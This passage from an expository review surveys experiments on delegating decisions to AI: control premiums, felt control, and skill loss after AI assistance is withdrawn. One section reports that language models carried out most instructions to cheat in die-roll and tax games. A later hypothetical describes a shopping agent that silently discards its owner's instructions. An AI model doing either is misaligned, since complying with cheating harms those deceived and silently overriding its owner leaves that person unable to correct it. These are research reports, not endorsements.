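0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136

She should therefore demand an effort of 40. Suppose she demands 55 instead. At 55, delegation would earn her 149.5 points on average, yet she treats it as no better than the 136 she can earn herself. The 13.5-point difference looks like a control premium.

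It might also reflect her attitude to risk, because the two arrangements spread her earnings differently. Bartling and colleagues added a second stage to test this. In each game, a principal's choices define two lotteries, one that she faces if she keeps the project and one that she faces if an agent who just meets her minimum takes over. She later saw all 20 lotteries from ten games in random order, with no hint of where they came from, and stated the smallest sure payment she would accept in place of each. A computer then drew an offer at random. If the offer was at least as high as her figure, she received it, and otherwise she played the lottery. She does best by stating her true figure, because it determines whether she gets the offer but not how large the offer is.

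If the principal was indifferent between the two arrangements in the first stage, then

value of the lottery she controls + value of the right to decide = value of the delegation lottery

Any gap between the two lotteries' prices therefore measures how much she valued the right to decide. On average, the 69 principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the other lotteries. The gap was positive for 83% of them and negative for 16%, and the average gap was positive in all ten games. Doubling every payoff roughly doubled the gap, so people were paying more than a token sum to stay in charge.

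The 16.7% gap is between sure payments. The gap in expected payoffs is 7.1%, which is the figure to compare with other estimates of the control premium. The two probably differ partly because a principal who runs the project pays for her effort even when it fails. That makes keeping control riskier, and cautious people value a risky lottery at less than its expected payoff.

Bartling and colleagues also checked other explanations for the premium. A separate test of loss aversion did not predict it, which is evidence against the idea that people kept the right to decide because they hate losing what they already have. Principals did not seem to think that their personal touch brought luck, since 91% would pay nothing to roll the dice that settled their own earnings. The right to decide did include power over another player's income, but the premium was smallest where the two players' interests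 clashed most. It should have been largest there if people enjoyed that power for its own sake. People may be more comfortable making a decision that also helps the other player.

### Starting from indifference

In *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), Freundt, Herz and Kopp removed the other player's stake and reversed the order of the two stages. They first found options between which a person was indifferent, so that choosing could not improve the outcome, and then measured how much that person valued making the choice. Their main data come from 1,422 online participants.

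In the first step, lottery A offers a 75% chance of 1,600 points and a 25% chance of 600, for an average of 1,350. Lottery B pays either 600 points or a larger prize, with equal probability. Over ten choices, a program adjusts B's larger prize until the person likes both lotteries equally. For someone who doesn't mind risk, that prize is 2,100, because B then also averages 1,350, while a cautious person needs a larger prize. The program also includes choices that a consistent person could answer in only one way, to gauge how far to trust the result.

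In the second step, the person sees the two matched lotteries and ten prices, one price at a time. At each price, they can pay to choose a lottery themselves or let an anonymous participant with nothing at stake choose for them. Some prices are negative, so the person receives a bonus for choosing. Anyone who turns down a bonus is in effect paying not to choose.

The average premium was 67 points, or 5.0% of the expected value of lottery A. That average combines people with opposite tastes:

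| | Share of participants | Average price, as a share of expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Would pay neither way | 19.1% | 0% |
| Would pay not to choose | 27.1% | 9% |

The median was 12 points, less than 1% of the expected value. So the typical participant cared very little who chose, and a minority who cared a lot pulled up the average.

The result depends on whether the first step found the point at which participants were indifferent. Among the most consistent half of the participants, any remaining advantage from choosing was worth less than 1% of the lottery's value, while their average premium was 5.6%. The 743 people who ended up choosing also split almost evenly between the two lotteries. However, Freundt and colleagues had to exclude 370 people whose indifference point they could not locate. The stakes were also tiny, with 67 points worth less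 than 7p. When students in a Swiss laboratory played for more money, the average premium was 43 points and the median was zero.

In another version, participants could leave the choice to a coin toss instead of a person. The average premium halved to 33 points, and among the most consistent participants it was 15 points, too small to distinguish from zero. People may therefore pay much of the premium to avoid having another person choose for them. The comparison is imperfect because Freundt and colleagues recruited the coin-toss group more than a year after the others. They also point out that some people may dislike randomness and others may enjoy it, which would affect their willingness to leave a choice to chance even if they didn't value autonomy.

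A coin, like a machine, has no will of its own, but it doesn't calculate anything. A shopping agent that compares 300 kettles may seem to its owner more like a coin or more like a meddling stranger, and an experimenter can't tell which from the coin-toss result.

Replacing the pricing task with a questionnaire would make a trial much cheaper, but the trial would then measure something else. Freundt and colleagues compared people's prices with their scores on five established survey measures, which cover autonomy in daily life, belief in one's own abilities, the sense that one's actions determine what happens, desire for control, and perceived freedom. None was significantly related to the price, even though most of the scales agreed well with one another. The surveys mainly measure how much control people think they have, while the price measures how much one more decision is worth to them.

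### How large is the premium?

The results of these experiments differ widely. In the earlier worked example, the person's own decision was worth $8 on average, and delegating was efficient unless they would pay more than about 96 cents to keep the decision.

| Experiment | Who decides instead | Average premium, relative to the value of one's own decision | Premium on an $8 decision |
|---|---|---|---|
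| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues | Adviser with a known success rate | 51% | $4.05 |
| Bartling and colleagues | Agent with interests of their own | 7.1% | $0.57 |
| Freundt and colleagues | Stranger with nothing at stake | 5.0% | $0.40 |
| Freundt and colleagues, coin toss | Coin | 2.4% | $0.19 |

Only the first of the four estimates would rule out delegation for the average person. It also comes from the study with the smallest sample and the least control over what participants believed. Freundt and colleagues suggest that their figure is lower than earlier ones because their method removes more of the other motives for keeping a decision, which seems right.

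Averages are a poor guide to whether a particular person should delegate, though. In Freundt and colleagues' data, half of those who would pay to choose offered more than 136 points, or about 10% of the lottery's value. The 96 cents in the example is 12% of $8, so if the same percentages held, fewer than 27% of people would value choosing enough to keep the decision. But the percentages come from small gambles and may well not hold for other decisions. People may care more about choosing a flat and less about choosing washing powder.

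### When the delegate is a machine

In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues used the term *algorithm aversion* for people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it outperforms a human. If researchers offer people only a machine and they refuse it, the researchers can't distinguish this aversion from a control premium. They can separate the two by also offering the same people a human delegate.

In two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025, *Delegating in the Age of AI*) asked participants to state separately how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent distrust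 of AI may mostly be a wish to keep the decision. If so, making an agent more trustworthy will only partly overcome people's reluctance to use it.

Some people delegate even moral decisions to an AI, although people tend to tell researchers that machines should not make them. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave participants a choice between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven. Before deciding, participants could hand the choice over at no cost, some to an AI and others to another participant. The researchers paid out one donation in ten. Among 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI, compared with 6.75% to a person. In larger German and American samples, the shares were 27.8% and 18.3%.

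In those larger samples, some participants knew that the donation was hypothetical. Real consequences made people more willing to delegate to an AI and less willing to delegate to a person:

| | Delegated to AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |
| Real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |

Hüholt and Szech attribute part of the AI's appeal to the wish to shed responsibility, a form of moral distance. They also found that people who could delegate to an AI rated its ability to make such choices higher when the donation was real (2.81 on a five-point scale) than when it wasn't (2.63). People who could delegate only to a person rated AI the same either way. A real donation doesn't make an AI more capable, so those who could delegate to one seem to have persuaded themselves that it was better at these choices.

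This is a problem for experimenters who measure the control premium by asking people how good they think the system is and subtracting the effect of that opinion. If people rate a system more highly because they want to be rid of a decision, the subtraction removes part of what the experimenter is trying to measure. Freundt and colleagues' approach avoids this by using options that a person likes equally, so a better judge couldn't improve the choice.

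In most of these experiments people could decide alone. Users of commercial agents often choose instead between an agent that asks before acting and one that acts without asking. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, tested how much that difference matters. Participants read descriptions of a human expert and an algorithm, and rated on a seven-point scale which they would use. Each was described as either giving advice that the participant could reject or making the decision automatically (full delegation), and as offering either a high or a low benefit.

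In an investment scenario with 211 people, raising an adviser's expected return from 3% to 21% moved preferences towards that adviser by more than two points, while leaving the final say with the participant moved them by about half a point. When another 210 people had £1 of real money to invest, keeping the final say had no detectable effect. But in a dating scenario, where an expert or algorithm picked a partner for an evening, keeping the final say moved preferences by 1.7 points, compared with about 1.3 points for raising the accuracy of the match from 75% to 95%.

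The domain clearly matters, since the effect of having the final say was roughly three times as large in the dating scenario as in the investment one. It is harder to compare how much the final say mattered relative to the benefits, because a sevenfold return is a much bigger improvement than 20 percentage points of accuracy. Participants slightly preferred the human in the dating scenario and showed no clear preference in either investment experiment. The small stakes also weaken the real-money result, because only 18p separated the better return from the worse one, and few people would insist on the final say over £1.

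People may also want the right to overrule because they expect to profit from it. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 participants play managers of competing firms. Two firms sell the same product to 60 simulated customers, who buy from the cheaper firm and will pay up to 4. If both firms charge 4, they split the market and earn 120 each. A firm that charges 3 while its rival charges 4 takes every customer and earns 180 that round.

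A third of the participants set every price themselves. The others could adopt an algorithm at the start of each of five games. For half of these participants, the algorithm's prices were binding for the whole game. The other half received its prices as recommendations, which they could change each round. The algorithm charges 4 as long as its rival does. If the rival undercuts it, it drops to 1, and it returns to 4 once both firms have charged 1 for a round. A rival that undercuts it therefore gains 60 points in that round but loses 90 in the next, when each firm earns 30 instead of 120.

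Adoption ranged from 45% to 86% across games and treatments. It fell over time whether or not participants could override the algorithm, but it was higher when they could. This difference is not a control premium, because participants might have wanted the override to undercut a rival or respond to a human who did not follow the algorithm's rules. Participants repeatedly overrode the algorithm and undercut its prices. By the last game, prices were lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it, so firms earned less and customers paid less.

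People's willingness to delegate also depends on what the algorithm is trying to do. *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a project summary from the Swiss economics institute TWI, describes an experiment in which people could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. Most were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximised expected value. Noticeably fewer delegated to one that tried to predict from their earlier choices what they would have chosen, while avoiding obvious mistakes. Dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices was not a main reason for the difference.

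That is a problem for designers who hope that people will find an agent more acceptable if it learns their tastes. One possible explanation is that people cannot easily maximise expected value themselves, so an algorithm that does so is useful to them, whereas one that imitates their judgement does little except save them time. Another is that people know what the expected-value algorithm is for, but have to take the imitating one on trust.

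### Would the price change after months of delegating?

The control premium measures how much someone values making a decision when asked. It puts a figure on Sen's point that people can value choosing as well as what they get. But none of these prices is evidence that delegation erodes agency, because they don't show whether delegation has changed that value. They also don't show whether someone can still decide well alone, since a person who would pay 14% to choose may have lost that skill years ago.

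People's willingness to delegate shifts with experience, at least over short periods. *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, from the German research centre RC Trust, reports on games in which players could hand their moves to an AI. Players were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing themselves, and less likely if it had earned them less. TWI, however, found that people mostly stuck to their first decision about whether to delegate. Even when players do return to a profitable agent, they have learnt something about the agent, and their taste for choosing may not have changed.

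It is also unclear whether delegation would strengthen or weaken that taste. People who get used to delegating may stop caring about decisions they once wanted to make. But Freundt and colleagues note that autonomy may work like an ordinary good, which is worth less the more of it a person already has. If so, someone whose agent makes nearly every decision would pay more for one extra choice. The premium could therefore rise because someone has too little control, or fall because they have stopped minding.

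To run the before-and-after comparison suggested earlier, experimenters could recruit people who still do their own grocery shopping and randomly assign half of them to let an agent do it for six months. Everyone would complete Freundt and colleagues' two steps before the start, after three months and after six. The experimenters would have to find each person's indifference point again each time, because tastes may have shifted. They could use both lotteries and pairs of grocery baskets, adding cash to the less attractive basket until the person liked both equally. They would test the agent, a stranger and a coin as the delegate in turn, to separate the wish to choose from the dislike of a particular chooser.

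The effect of delegating on the premium is then

(after − before, among those who delegated) − (after − before, among those who did not)

Suppose the average falls from 67 points to 30 among those who delegated, and from 67 to 55 in the comparison group. Delegation would account for a fall of 25 points, and the other 12 might reflect boredom with the questions. The comparison group also controls for the tendency of people who name an extreme price the first time to name a more ordinary one the next, whether or not they have delegated.

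After six months, the experimenters would take the agent away for two months and measure everyone's premium again. If the premium had fallen and then recovered once people were choosing their own groceries, habit would be the likely cause. If it stayed low, that would be better evidence of a settled preference, because people would have tried both delegating and choosing and still not much wanted to choose. If it fell for lotteries as well as groceries, delegating one task would have reduced their desire to choose in general.

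Such a trial would have to be large. Freundt and colleagues' figures imply that individual prices vary with a standard deviation of about 190 points, nearly three times the average premium. If people's first and last prices correlate at 0.5, which is a guess, the experimenters would need about 500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the premium. They should also report how many people's prices rose and how many fell, because the average could stay the same if people who like choosing and people who dislike it both became more indifferent.

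Some people assigned to the agent will refuse to use it or give it up after a week, and they are likely to be the ones who most want to choose for themselves. Leaving them out would make the delegating group seem to care less about control than it does. The analysis therefore has to count everyone in the group they were assigned to, even those who went back to doing their own shopping.

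## Measuring felt control and responsibility

A price measures how much someone wants to make a decision, but not whether they feel they made it. The simplest way to find out is to ask them to rate how far they caused or controlled the outcome. Rating scales are cheap and work for any decision, from steering a cursor to choosing a flat. But people may give the answer that makes them look competent, or base their rating on how things turned out. They may also feel responsible without feeling in control, like a parent whose child has broken a neighbour's window, so a questionnaire needs separate items for the two.

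Psychologists also have an indirect measure, *intentional binding*. *Beyond the "urge to move"* explains that when people press a button and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they tend to judge the press as later and the tone as earlier than when each happens alone. They read both times off a clock on a screen. If someone judges the press to be 15 milliseconds later and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier, the judged interval has shrunk by 60 milliseconds. In a simpler version, people estimate the whole interval, and researchers subtract the true interval from the estimate. If the tone came after 750 milliseconds and a participant says 600, the result is −150 milliseconds.

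Many researchers treat stronger binding as a sign of stronger felt control. The measure is appealing because participants only judge time, so wanting to look competent is unlikely to affect their answers.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures in a flight simulator. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise watched their aircraft follow a route until another aircraft blocked it. Avoiding it took three steps, which the computer took over one at a time:

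| Automation level | Chooses the new heading | Dials it in | Presses the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Computer | Person | Person |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message then reported whether the manoeuvre had worked, after a delay of 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, and participants estimated the delay. With each step the computer took over, their estimates grew longer, which means weaker binding. Their ratings of how much they had caused the manoeuvre, on a scale from 0 to 3, also fell.

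The ratings are unsurprising because people who did less correctly said they had caused less. The time estimates are more interesting because participants at the first three levels finished with the same button press and waited the same delays, yet the earlier steps still affected how long the wait seemed. The comparison with full automation is harder to interpret because participants pressed nothing and had to time the delay from a light and a sound. Automation had no detectable effect at the shortest delay.

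### Agency or causation?

Early experiments suggested that binding depends on intention, because it disappeared when a magnetic pulse to the brain made a person's finger move. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that these experiments had methodological flaws and that later studies found about as much binding without any intended action. If so, binding might reflect only a belief that one event caused another, regardless of who was responsible.

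*The developmental profile of temporal binding* supports a middle position. Participants judged the delay between two events as shorter when one caused the other, even if an experimenter triggered the first event, and shorter still if they triggered it themselves. So acting seems to strengthen the effect, though the effect can occur without it. The cockpit result is therefore ambiguous. As the computer did more, participants there may have felt less in control, or they may have seen a weaker causal link between the button and the message.

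In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) later found the opposite effect in one condition. They analysed data from 34 people who watched a cloud of moving dots and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. On half the trials, a computer chose the arrow and the participant had to press it. If binding tracks felt control, imposing the choice should weaken binding. When the computer displayed its confidence in each option, imposing the choice made no clear difference. When it displayed nothing, binding was stronger for imposed choices (156 milliseconds) than for free ones (121 milliseconds).

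Binding was also stronger with an unreliable system than with a reliable one. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that people put more mental effort into a task when they can't count on the system, and that binding reflects this effort. That is plausible, but if so, a worse system could raise the score simply by needing more supervision. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) gives another reason for caution. When people coordinated their movements with a partner, binding reflected their sense of agency if the partner was human but not if it was a computer.

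On this evidence, binding is a poor choice as the main measure in a trial of AI agents. It also works only when the effect follows the action within seconds, and a kettle that an agent orders today may not arrive until tomorrow. Experimenters therefore have to rely mostly on participants' ratings.

### What AI users report

Beacock and colleagues studied 51 daily chatbot users and sorted their reported gains in agency into five kinds: completing tasks, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with other people, and navigating complex systems such as health services. Participants mentioned the last kind least often. Many who felt more capable in their own lives still felt powerless over what AI would do to society. Some noticed both gains and losses. One participant, Travis, was relieved to have help with data analysis, but he had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum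 and worried that he was "getting dumb".

Home interviews are a good way to uncover such mixtures, which a single question about agency would average out. The researchers also interviewed twelve participants together with a friend or relative, to compare what people said about themselves with what others saw. But the method cannot establish that chatbots caused the gains. Charmaine, in Singapore, credited chatbots with better pay and more respect from male colleagues. She may be right, but another year of experience might have had the same effect.

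In 2026, Sarah Baldeo of Middlesex University asked a much larger group, 1,923 workers in the United States and Canada, to use AI for realistic tasks such as planning a salary negotiation or interpreting ambiguous data. Those who accepted the output with little or no change tended to feel that the AI was doing the thinking, according to *Letting AI Do Your Work Erodes Your Confidence*, a summary from the Mexican university UDLAP. They reported less confidence in their own reasoning and less ownership of their ideas, while those who edited, questioned or rejected suggestions felt more confident. The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026) reports that Baldeo blamed "the degree of passive acceptance" rather than AI use itself.

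Baldeo's participants used the AI as they normally would, so they chose how passive to be. Accepting the output may have lowered their confidence, but people who already doubted their reasoning also had more reason to accept it. Lila, an American whom Beacock and colleagues met, had long assumed that other people's work was better than hers, and came to think the same of whatever ChatGPT wrote. AfroTech's *Study finds more reliance on GenAI is linked to lower confidence* reports that Baldeo recruited through LinkedIn, online forums and professional networks. Even a large sample recruited this way can't establish how common the pattern is among workers in general.

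An experimenter could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people either to submit an AI's draft unchanged or to revise it first. If those who submitted it unchanged later felt less confident, passivity would be the cause. Giving other participants the same draft but telling them a colleague wrote it would show whether it matters that the draft came from a machine.

### Does delegating make people behave worse?

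People who feel less responsible for a decision may allow themselves things that they would not do in person. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a die. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to do it:

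| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By choosing the examples that trained the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were similar in a second experiment, in which participants could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that the dial lets people profit from a lie without having to spell it out. Part of the drop may come from how they classified honesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who picked a setting at random would have been classified as honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings held when they analysed the size of the reported rolls instead, so the classification can't explain the whole drop.

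These experiments measured what people did, and only indirectly how responsible they felt. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions, but could not clearly interpret the answers.

Adding a human delegate, as in the tests of algorithm aversion, shows how much of such an effect is due to the machine:

effect of any delegation = result with a human delegate − result alone

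extra effect of the machine = result with a machine − result with a human delegate

Delegation can change people's behavior and weaken their sense of agency even when no machine is involved. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment in which people who could choose a human agent to share out money for them tended to pick the agents who gave least, and donations fell. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on human–machine interaction, reports that people had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves.

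In later experiments, Köbis and colleagues compared machine and human delegates, with participants writing their instructions in ordinary language. Participants described about a quarter of their die-roll instructions as requests for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, participants intended machine delegates to declare 82.9% of the income and human delegates 85.0%.

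Using a machine instead of a human had more effect on whether requests to cheat were carried out than on whether people made them. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may comply more or less often. A human agent may refuse on moral grounds, and a person who switches to a machine that complies loses that check, even if they feel exactly as responsible as before.

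The best comparison for felt responsibility comes from the donation experiments of Hüholt and Szech. People who delegated rated their responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than people who decided themselves, and the gap was a further 0.24 points wider when the delegate was an AI. Most of the difference was therefore associated with delegating at all, rather than with delegating to an AI. But delegating may not have caused the difference, because participants chose whether to delegate, and those who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to do so.

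Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), isolated the machine's effect in a different way. In a dictator game, participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient who had no say. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% delegated the transfer, although doing so took much longer, and they gave significantly less than those who didn't delegate. A control condition used the same procedure with an ordinary computer program instead of ChatGPT, to rule out explanations such as greater distance from the recipient.

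Self-selection is a weaker objection here than usual because generous people, who would have been expected to give more without ChatGPT, were more likely to involve it. Participants who assigned ChatGPT more responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to use it. But they may have been justifying a choice they wanted to make anyway, as Hüholt and Szech's participants seem to have done when they rated AI as more capable. The experiment compared an apparent agent with a mere program, but it had no human go-between, so it can't show whether a machine's effect differs from a person's.

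In another dictator game, delegation to AI had the opposite effect. RC Trust reports first results from an experimental programme by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis, designed for 3,200 participants, in which delegating made people more generous. It made them less cooperative in three other games:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate.
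- In the Stag Hunt, cooperating pays only if the other player cooperates too.
- In the Snowdrift Game, each player would rather the other did the work, but would do it alone rather than leave it undone.

A difference in how participants used AI may explain the conflict over the dictator game. Tontrup and Sprigman's participants used ChatGPT to deliver the money, whereas Terrucha and Köbis's participants set rules or goals, or chose training data, for an AI that then made the choices. Someone who writes a rule in advance may think harder about what is fair than someone who is about to hand over cash, though neither experiment tests this. Both experiments make it hard to maintain that delegating to AI simply makes people more selfish. The programme compares AI delegation with deciding in person, so it can't show how much of the change a human delegate would have produced.

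### When felt control and effective control part

In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) had people use a joystick to follow a moving target on a screen. A computer secretly moved the cursor closer to the centre of the target. At 33% automation it removed a third of the participant's error, and at 100% the joystick did nothing. After each trial, participants rated how much control they had over the cursor on a scale from 1 to 7.

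Felt control was higher at 33% automation than under full manual control, not significantly different at 66%, 80%, 85% or 90%, and lower only at 95% and 100%. Yet the joystick's influence shrank with each increase in automation. At 90%, a movement that would have shifted the cursor 100 pixels away from the target shifted it only 10. If the computer had chosen the wrong target and the right one was 300 pixels away, a participant who aimed perfectly at the right one would have moved the cursor only 30 pixels towards it, while feeling about as much in control as someone steering unaided.

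Assistance probably raises felt control because people take credit for good results, so comparisons of felt control need matched outcomes. Ueda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which assistance raised felt control even when participants knew about it. A shopping agent that discards its owner's worst instructions without telling them could make the owner feel like a better shopper, until it discards a good instruction that it has misclassified as bad.

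Felt control can also fall while effective control rises. For example, a man with a nut allergy might read labels in a hurry when he shops and miss one unsafe product in ten. He then lets an agent fill the basket. It highlights every product whose recipe has changed and buys nothing until he approves, and he now misses one unsafe product in a hundred. He may feel that the agent did the shopping and rate himself lower as the cause of what was bought. But he now changes the outcome more often when he has good reason to.

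A trial therefore needs a *pairing rule* under which researchers interpret reports of felt control only alongside a behavioural measure from the same people doing the same task. The measure might be how many planted errors they correct or how well they decide once the system is removed. Asking people how confident they are cannot replace it. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports on research in which people using tools such as ChatGPT did better on logical reasoning tests than people working alone, but consistently overestimated how well they had done. *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* (Cheatle and Banks, 2026) found that handing mental work to an AI made people worse at matching their confidence to their accuracy.

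With planted errors as the behavioural measure, the possible results after a period of delegation are:

| Felt control | Share of planted errors corrected | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | People have gained effective control and feel it |
| Rises | Falls | People feel in charge of results that they are less able to correct |
| Falls | Rises | People feel less involved but have more power over the result |
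| Falls | Falls | People have lost effective control and feel it |

The second row is the most dangerous for someone running a trial, because participants would not complain. A satisfaction survey would make the trial look successful if ratings rose from 4.8 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale, even if the share of errors that people corrected fell from 80% to 55%.

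## Testing whether people can still decide without the system

A *withdrawal test* measures independent capacity by taking the system away and comparing former users with people who never had it. It has six steps, each of which rules out a different explanation for a poor result:

1. Everyone does the task unaided. This pretest shows whether one group was weaker from the start.
2. The experimenter randomly assigns people to use the system or to work without it. If people chose for themselves, those who already found the task hard might choose the system, and their difficulty would look like its effect.
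3. Both groups do the same tasks for the same length of time, so that neither has seen less of the material.
4. The experimenter removes the system. The comparison group loses something too, such as a help panel, so that both groups experience a sudden change on the screen.
5. Everyone does the same new tasks unaided and under supervision. This rules out harder questions for one group, as well as secret help.
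6. Everyone takes another unaided test weeks later. If the former users have caught up by then, their poor result was temporary.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, illustrates the need for random assignment. Participants worked in three phases, with AI help available only in the second. In the last phase, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, and those who had not solved 3.86. The help may have held them back, but slower solvers also had more reason to ask for it. The researchers randomly varied the cost of the help, which is a good way to address this problem because it influences how often people ask, regardless of their skill. People's scores with AI also systematically overestimated how well they would do alone, so assisted scores can't replace the final test without AI.

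Supervising these tests is hard. In the first pilot for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did so after explicit warnings, and Shen and Tamkin eventually moved to a platform where they could record participants' screens. Secret AI use can distort the result in either direction. If people in the comparison group use AI during the practice period, they miss the same practice as the AI group, and the gap between the groups narrows. If they use it during the final test, their scores rise and the AI group looks worse than it is.

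### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest example so far. It reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 12 increasingly hard fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3. Some had an AI assistant, GPT-5, in a sidebar. It had already been given each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants who had used the assistant solved 57% of them, compared with 74% in the comparison group.

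That gap is hard to trust because far more people were excluded from the comparison group than from the AI group. Liu and colleagues removed anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Someone who could not do fractions could still solve three by copying from the AI, but not by working alone. The rules removed only 6 of the 191 AI users but 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group, which therefore lost many of its weakest members. If those 43 would have solved a tenth of the test problems, including them would bring the comparison group down to about 57% as well.

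Liu and colleagues noticed this problem and fixed it in the second experiment. All 667 participants first took an unaided pretest of three easy problems, and the researchers excluded those who solved none or failed the attention check. This removed similar shares of the two groups, 11.7% and 12.9%. The researchers also gave the comparison group a sidebar with worked solutions to the pretest, and removed it at the same point as they removed the other group's AI. The third experiment used the same design for reading comprehension. Its 201 participants read pairs of short texts and chose how the writer of one would respond to the other.

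| Experiment | Solved by former AI users | Solved by comparison group | Skipped by former AI users | Skipped by comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions, uneven exclusions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, exclusions repaired | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The repair cut the fractions gap from 17 percentage points to 6. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 6 points only about 2% of the time, so some effect probably remains. The evidence that people give up sooner is weaker. In the second and largest experiment, the overall difference in skipping was not statistically significant. It was significant in the reading experiment, where Liu and colleagues also counted answers made in under five seconds as skips, since nobody could have read the texts that quickly.

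Skipped problems count as wrong, so the extra skipping could account for up to about half of the gap in each experiment. Former users also made more mistakes on the problems they attempted. But participants earned the same whatever they answered, and were told so in the instructions. They had no financial reason to keep working on a fraction, whereas someone choosing a pension does. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how hard people try when little is at stake than about how they make important decisions.

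The fractions test also had only three problems, one of which exactly repeated a practice problem. People in the comparison group had to work that problem out during practice, while an AI user might only have copied the answer. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore come from the comparison group remembering that one problem. The reading test had no such repeat, and its gap was wider than the corrected fractions gap.

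After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI users how they had used it:

| Reported use | Number of people | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, and that choice may reflect their skill or motivation, so the results don't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is harmless. The 37 non-users solved every practice problem without AI, as the comparison group did, yet they scored 12 points higher on the test. The AI can't have caused that difference. The groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest was a crude measure made up of three easy problems. It may have missed differences in skill or motivation among the people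 who asked for answers, as well as among the non-users. Liu and colleagues accept that the split is not necessarily causal. To find out, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to an AI that gives answers or one that gives only hints.

### Schoolwork and programming

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with nearly a thousand high school students. It took place in Turkey in autumn 2023, across about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, another with a tutoring chatbot that offered hints without giving away the answer, and a third with neither.

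The ordinary chatbot raised students' practice grades by 48%, but once it was taken away they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. The tutor raised practice grades by 127%, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that its users did only about as well on the test as students who had practised alone. So the design of a system can prevent most of the harm. The hints may not be the only reason the tutor did less harm, since its much larger effect on practice grades suggests that it differed from the ordinary chatbot in other ways too. Students could not have judged their own learning reliably, because those who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learnt, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

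Shen and Tamkin tested professional skills by giving 52 programmers two tasks and up to 35 minutes to complete them using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower. (Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27.) The AI users were not significantly faster on average, but all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second.

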